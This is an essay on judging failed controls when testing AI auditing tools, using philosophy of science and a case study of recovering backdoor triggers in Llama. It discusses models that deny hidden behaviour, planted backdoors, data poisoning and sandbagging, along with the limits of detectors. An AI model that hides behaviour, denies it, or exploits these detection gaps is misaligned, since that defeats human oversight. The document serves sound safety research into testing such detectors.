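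Tests on planted signals are most convincing when the tool fails. If planting makes a behaviour easier to find, a tool that misses a planted behaviour is unlikely to find a natural one. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 model organisms that discuss their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and then deny it when asked. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes were ineffective in that study's tests of hidden goals. Seven of their own eight organisms came from that study, and their newer probes scored above 0.90 on five of the eight. Researchers could therefore use planted models both to find a weakness in the probes and to measure later improvement. However, a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", had a median score of 0.913 on the same eight organisms, against 0.908 for one of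 the main probes.

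## When a failed control counts against the method

Suppose a backdoor detector doesn't flag a model that researchers trained to have a backdoor. The researchers expected a flag because they assumed that the detector works, that the training had planted the backdoor, that the threshold was sensible, that the code had no bugs and that whoever ran the detector knew how to use it. One false assumption is enough to explain the missing flag, so the result doesn't show that the detector is at fault.

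Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, described this problem in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his conclusion that a failed prediction reveals at least one error among the assumptions behind it, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". In logical form:

- If the method works and the setup is sound, the control passes.
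- The control fails.
- Therefore the method doesn't work, or the setup isn't sound, or both.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all beliefs. A person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs. Likewise, someone determined to defend a detector can always blame the test.

Blaming another assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, they tried the same defence and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit. Astronomers could not have told the two cases apart in advance by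 logic alone. The defence was reasonable both times because they proposed a specific fault that they could look for. A researcher who blames the setup for a failed control should also propose a specific fault that can be looked for.

Duhem thought that physicists were badly placed to find the fault. In a comparison quoted in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, he likened them to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Researchers who test a tool on a model they trained themselves are often closer to the watchmaker. They can measure the backdoor without the detector, run the detector on another model, and replace one part of the test at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this access as an advantage over other sciences. But nobody can yet tell from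 a model's internals whether it believes a false statement that it makes.

### The experimenters' regress

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists looking for something nobody has detected before face a circular problem in checking their instruments, which he called the experimenters' regress. They can tell that a detector works only if it gives the correct result, but they need a working detector to learn what the correct result is.

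Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves by the American physicist Joseph Weber, decades before LIGO. Weber used a large aluminium bar that should vibrate when a wave passed. According to Feiten's slides on Collins's argument, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected about seven peaks a day. Six other experiments found nothing, either because there were no waves strong enough to detect or because the detectors weren't good enough. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) describes how ambiguous a null result seemed to the scientists who had one, since it could also mean that they lacked the skill to find the waves.

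The regress doesn't arise when success is obvious. Collins gives the example of a type of laser that was very hard to build. Nobody argued about whether a particular one worked, because a working one could vaporize concrete.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the philosophy of experiments, replied that scientists can break the circle by calibrating the instrument, which means testing it on a substitute signal of known strength. As Franklin (1998) explains in *Experiment in Physics*, Weber's critics injected pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them. Neither Weber nor his critics could detect such pulses using Weber's method of analysis. Weber suggested that real waves might come in longer pulses, which his method would detect better. The critics then applied his method to their own data and also searched for long pulses, but still found nothing.

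Collins replied that an injected pulse is only a surrogate for the real signal. Calibration assumes that the two affect the detector in nearly the same way, and a critic can dispute this. For example, an electrostatic push on one end of a bar differs from a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar. One researcher tried to imitate the real signal more closely by calibrating a detector with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins notes that Weber could have rejected this too, because the pull of a nearby object differs from a wave. Collins thinks Weber weakened his case by accepting calibration at all.

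Franklin and Slobodan Perovic answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave dispute was unusual, because in most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and where its adequacy is unclear, physicists work hard to show it. This seems right for physics, but tests of auditing tools look more like the unusual case. A planted behaviour is a surrogate for a natural one, and some tools respond to the two quite differently. The developer of a tool that misses planted behaviours can therefore argue, as Weber did, that it would do better on real ones. This argument is worth considering if the developer specifies the difference, because other researchers can then test it, as Weber's critics did with long pulses.

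Collins's objection applies mainly to positive controls. Franklin also mentions that Weber reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been taken four hours apart. These coincidences had to be false alarms, like those in LIGO's time-shifted recordings. In effect, Weber's analysis had failed a negative control, and this test did not require an artificial wave.

### How much a failure should lower confidence

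A simple calculation shows why the state of the setup matters so much. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that a method works. A working method on a sound setup passes the control 95% of the time. In every other combination, the control passes only 5% of the time, by luck. If *s* is the probability that the setup is sound, then

P(failure, if the method works) = 0.05*s* + 0.95(1 − *s*)

P(failure, if the method doesn't work) = 0.95

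With *s* = 0.5, the first probability is 0.025 + 0.475 = 0.5. Because the researcher started at even odds, the probability that the method works after a failure is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34

With *s* = 0.95, the first probability is only 0.095, and the answer is 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.95), or about 0.09.

| Probability that the setup is sound | Method works, after a failure | Method works, after a pass |
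|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 80% | 19% | 94% |
| 95% | 9% | 95% |
| 100% | 5% | 95% |

In the first row, the failure lowers confidence in both the setup and the method from 50% to 34%, so the researcher has no reason to blame one more than the other. If they then check the setup and find it sound, their confidence in the method drops to 5%. If they find it faulty, their confidence in the method returns to 50%, because the test gave no evidence about the method.

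Repeating a failed test is a poor substitute for checking its setup. If the method fails a second time on the same doubtful setup, confidence in the method falls only from 34% to 33%. Further failures can never lower it below a third, because a faulty setup would keep producing them. Failures on two separately built setups, each with a 50% chance of being sound, lower it to 22%. For an auditing tool, one run on a model that someone else trained differently is therefore more informative than five more runs on the same model.

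A pass looks informative in the last column even when the setup is doubtful, but this depends on the assumption that a faulty setup rarely produces a pass. If a faulty setup produced a pass half the time regardless of the method, a pass in the first row would raise confidence to only about 73%. Some controls are this lenient. Random speckle passes the weight randomization test, and a map that traces every visible detail will highlight a planted hospital tag whether or not the classifier uses it.

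One objection to calculations of this kind is that the starting numbers decide the result. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) discusses a well-known example by Jon Dorling. The Moon's motion was speeding up at a rate that didn't match a prediction based on Newton's theory and the assumption that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. Dorling imagined a scientist who was 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the assumption, and who thought the observed motion was 50 times more likely if the tides mattered than if Newton was wrong and the tides didn't matter. After the observation, this scientist is still 89.7% sure of Newton's theory but only 0.3% sure of the assumption about tides.

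Mayo points out that a scientist who swapped the roles of the theory and the assumption would reach the opposite conclusion by the same arithmetic. The calculation shows how someone with those beliefs would assign the blame, but not whether they would be right. Mayo instead asks whether the assumption has passed a severe test, roughly one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Until it has, a failed prediction is not good evidence against the theory. Nor is it good evidence against the assumption, which would need its own test. A researcher in this position should say that the cause of the failure is unknown.

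The objection applies to the table above, since the even odds and the 95% are invented. But both approaches lead to the same advice, which is to test the setup first. Testing it also makes the starting numbers matter less. A developer who is 90% sure of their own tool would still be 83% sure after a failure on the doubtful setup in the first row, and could reasonably carry on as before. After a failure on the setup that is 95% likely to be sound, they would be only 47% sure.

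### Questions to ask after a failed positive control

It is best to ask these questions in order, because a "no" to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Is the signal expressed? A model that doesn't show the planted behaviour is not a positive control for it. Few of the models trained on poisoned narratives learned the planted content well, so misses on the rest say little about how the tool handles a strong attack.

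2. Can another instrument find the signal, or can the same method find it when told the answer? If so, the signal was there to find. TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all the planted features when these were equally common, so the failure of the BatchTopK design on the same data counts against BatchTopK. If nothing finds the signal, the test itself becomes a suspect, as in the trial of St John's wort where the established antidepressant also failed.

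3. Does the same pipeline find a stronger signal? If it misses even a very strong one, there may be a bug. The attack that recovered no canaries under differential privacy passed this check, because it had recovered heavily repeated ones without it.

4. Is the signal above the method's detection limit and within its stated scope? If Microsoft's scanner misses a backdoor with varied responses, for example, this only confirms a limit that Microsoft had already stated.

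5. Did someone use the tool competently? In *AuditBench*, agents often left a tool untried, which is one source of the tool-to-agent gap.

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the failure counts against the method. The fifth question needs care because a developer can always say that people used the method wrong. That explanation is persuasive if the developer can show that a trained user succeeds without knowing the answer in advance. If almost nobody can use a tool well, the tool is flawed for anyone who has to rely on it, even if its output contains the signal.

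People are also more likely to ask these questions after a failure than after a success. Suppose a tool detects 50 of 100 planted behaviours, and its developers look for faults only in the 50 tests it failed. If they find a reason to discard half of those, the reported hit rate rises from 50% to 67%, even if the tests it passed had just as many faults. Deciding which models qualify before anyone runs the tool prevents this. The UK AI Security Institute did so for its sandbagging game by requiring models to improve by a minimum amount when given the password.

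### Questions to ask after a failed negative control

One false alarm doesn't necessarily count against a method. A method with a false-alarm rate of 5% will probably flag at least one of 20 clean models. Four or more flags would count against it, because a 5% rate should produce that many less than 2% of the time.

If a method raises too many false alarms on a negative control, researchers should check whether the control really lacks the signal. The auditing agent's alarm about the Kashmiri model, for example, was wrong about the customer but partly right, because the model did occasionally answer harmful requests. Networks with random weights may also contain the signal, because they can preserve structure from their input.

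When a control is judged by comparing two outputs, it may fail because of the similarity measure rather than the method. Cosine similarity barely registered changes in RISE saliency maps that other measures detected, so someone who used it alone would have failed RISE for the wrong reason. Testing the measure on a few pairs of maps known to be unrelated would have exposed the problem, because they would probably have had a high cosine similarity too.

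A correct method might also have given the same output, as Yona and Greenfeld argued in defence of Guided Backprop. Testing on a case where the correct outputs differ, as in their two-object images, avoids this problem. They suggest using such tasks to compare methods for a given purpose, rather than to rule a method out altogether.

These questions could also be used to excuse any false alarm, so the answer to each has to come from a new measurement. For example, before attributing a false alarm to a real problem in the clean model, someone has to send the model harmful requests and see what it does.

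### Which failures are decisive

A failed control is decisive when no fault in the setup could explain the failure. The clearest case is a method whose output provably doesn't depend on the model. An edge detector takes only an image as input, so it gives the same map for that image whatever the classifier. Duhem's problem hardly arises here, because no experiment is needed to show this. Better photographs or a better measure of similarity couldn't make the edge detector's output an explanation of the classifier.

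Similarly, the proof about interchange interventions means that a perfect score isn't evidence that the network uses the algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof doesn't apply to simpler maps, so it rules out only this version of the method.

Similar-looking outputs are much weaker evidence than a proof that the outputs can't differ. Guided Backprop's maps seemed not to depend on the model for ordinary photographs, but they clearly changed with the model on other tasks.

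Most other failures call for a narrower claim or a change to the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four faults that people often treat as one but that need different responses.

| Fault | What happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance, or a missing statistical correction, produced the finding | Correct the analysis and repeat it |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | Permit other kinds of explanation |
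| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Report all of them, or find an experiment that separates them |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researchers measured one thing and claimed another | Narrow the claim to what they measured |

Its own demonstration contains two of these faults. It fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, then looked for correlations between the activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, but only because the analysis didn't correct for making many comparisons. This was an estimation error, like the one in the dead salmon study. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment with some success. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to compute sentiment, and correcting for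 multiple comparisons wouldn't fix that mistake. The conclusion would have to be narrowed to the true claim that the activations contain some information about sentiment.

A method that raises many false alarms can also be useful if people use it only to suggest ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands for this reason. An auditor might be happy with a tool that produces nine useless leads for every good one, if leads take little effort to test and nobody reports them as findings.

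### An attempt to recover backdoor triggers

A discontinued project, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failed control counts against the method. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find what triggers a backdoor when they already knew what it does. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code, but not know when.

The researchers' methods work on the model's activations. The most successful one looks for a small set of sparse autoencoder features that make the model give the backdoor's response to ordinary prompts when added to the activations. The researchers then read the features' labels. For example, if the labels are about fruit, the trigger probably is too.

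They planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refuses to answer any prompt related to fruit, saying that it doesn't like fruit. Another gives a fixed reply only when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports. When a prompt mentions astrology in prophetic-sounding language, the third replies that the user shouldn't rely on pseudoscience. As a manipulation check, they tested each model on 100 new prompts with its trigger and 100 without it. The models gave the planted response to 91–96% of the prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of those without it.

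The method found all three triggers. In the astrology test, which was blinded, Hua trained the model and Qin knew only the fixed reply. Qin identified the trigger after adjusting the method's settings and trying prompts based on the features the method found.

The researchers then tried two more realistic tests:

- They trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. Knowing only that the model sometimes warns people about bananas, they looked for features related to peanuts. The method found changes to the activations that produced the warnings, but none of their leading features concerned peanuts. A simpler method listed food safety and gluten-free diets, along with thunderstorms and programming syntax.
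- They took the ordinary Llama model, supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as its answer to a request to name two moons, and looked for features related to Mars. The main method again found changes that produced the answer but no Mars feature among the top ten. The simpler method found one at only one of the three layers they tried, in a list that also included killing and biblical characters.

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic triggers may be harder to recover in general, which would probably make the whole approach unpromising. Alternatively, the researchers' particular methods may not be robust enough. For example, the methods are designed to reproduce an exact sentence, but the banana model might word its warning differently. They couldn't tell which explanation was right and moved on to other work on backdoors.

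The pipeline finds the simpler triggers, so it works in at least some cases. The paper reports how often the planted behaviour appears for the three simple models but not for the banana model. The banana model's training may also have made it a poor fit for the autoencoder, which came from the original Llama. That explanation doesn't apply to the Mars test, where the method also failed even though nobody had fine-tuned the model.

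The researchers assume that a few features related to the trigger are enough to produce the response, but they didn't choose the Mars test with this in mind. The most useful missing check is one they suggest, which is to compare features picked by hand with the changes that the method finds. If adding the Mars features makes the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", the search failed to find features that work. If it doesn't, there were no such features to find, and the assumption behind the method is wrong for this case.

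The successes need the same scrutiny. All three planted responses hint at their triggers, and a reader of the post asked whether the fruit features might come from the words "I don't like fruit" in the response. The researchers found the same features when they gave the method only "I won't answer". This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the model had learned the full sentence in training.

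A backdoor with an unrelated response would be a better test. The researchers' closest attempt was a model meant to give a certain kind of vague advice when users complained about working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that triggered the advice, but they were about having a stressful job in finance. The researchers largely discounted the experiment because the training hadn't gone as planned. By the first question in the list, that was a fair reason not to count it as a miss. It may even have been a partial success, since the prompts Qin found did trigger the behaviour.
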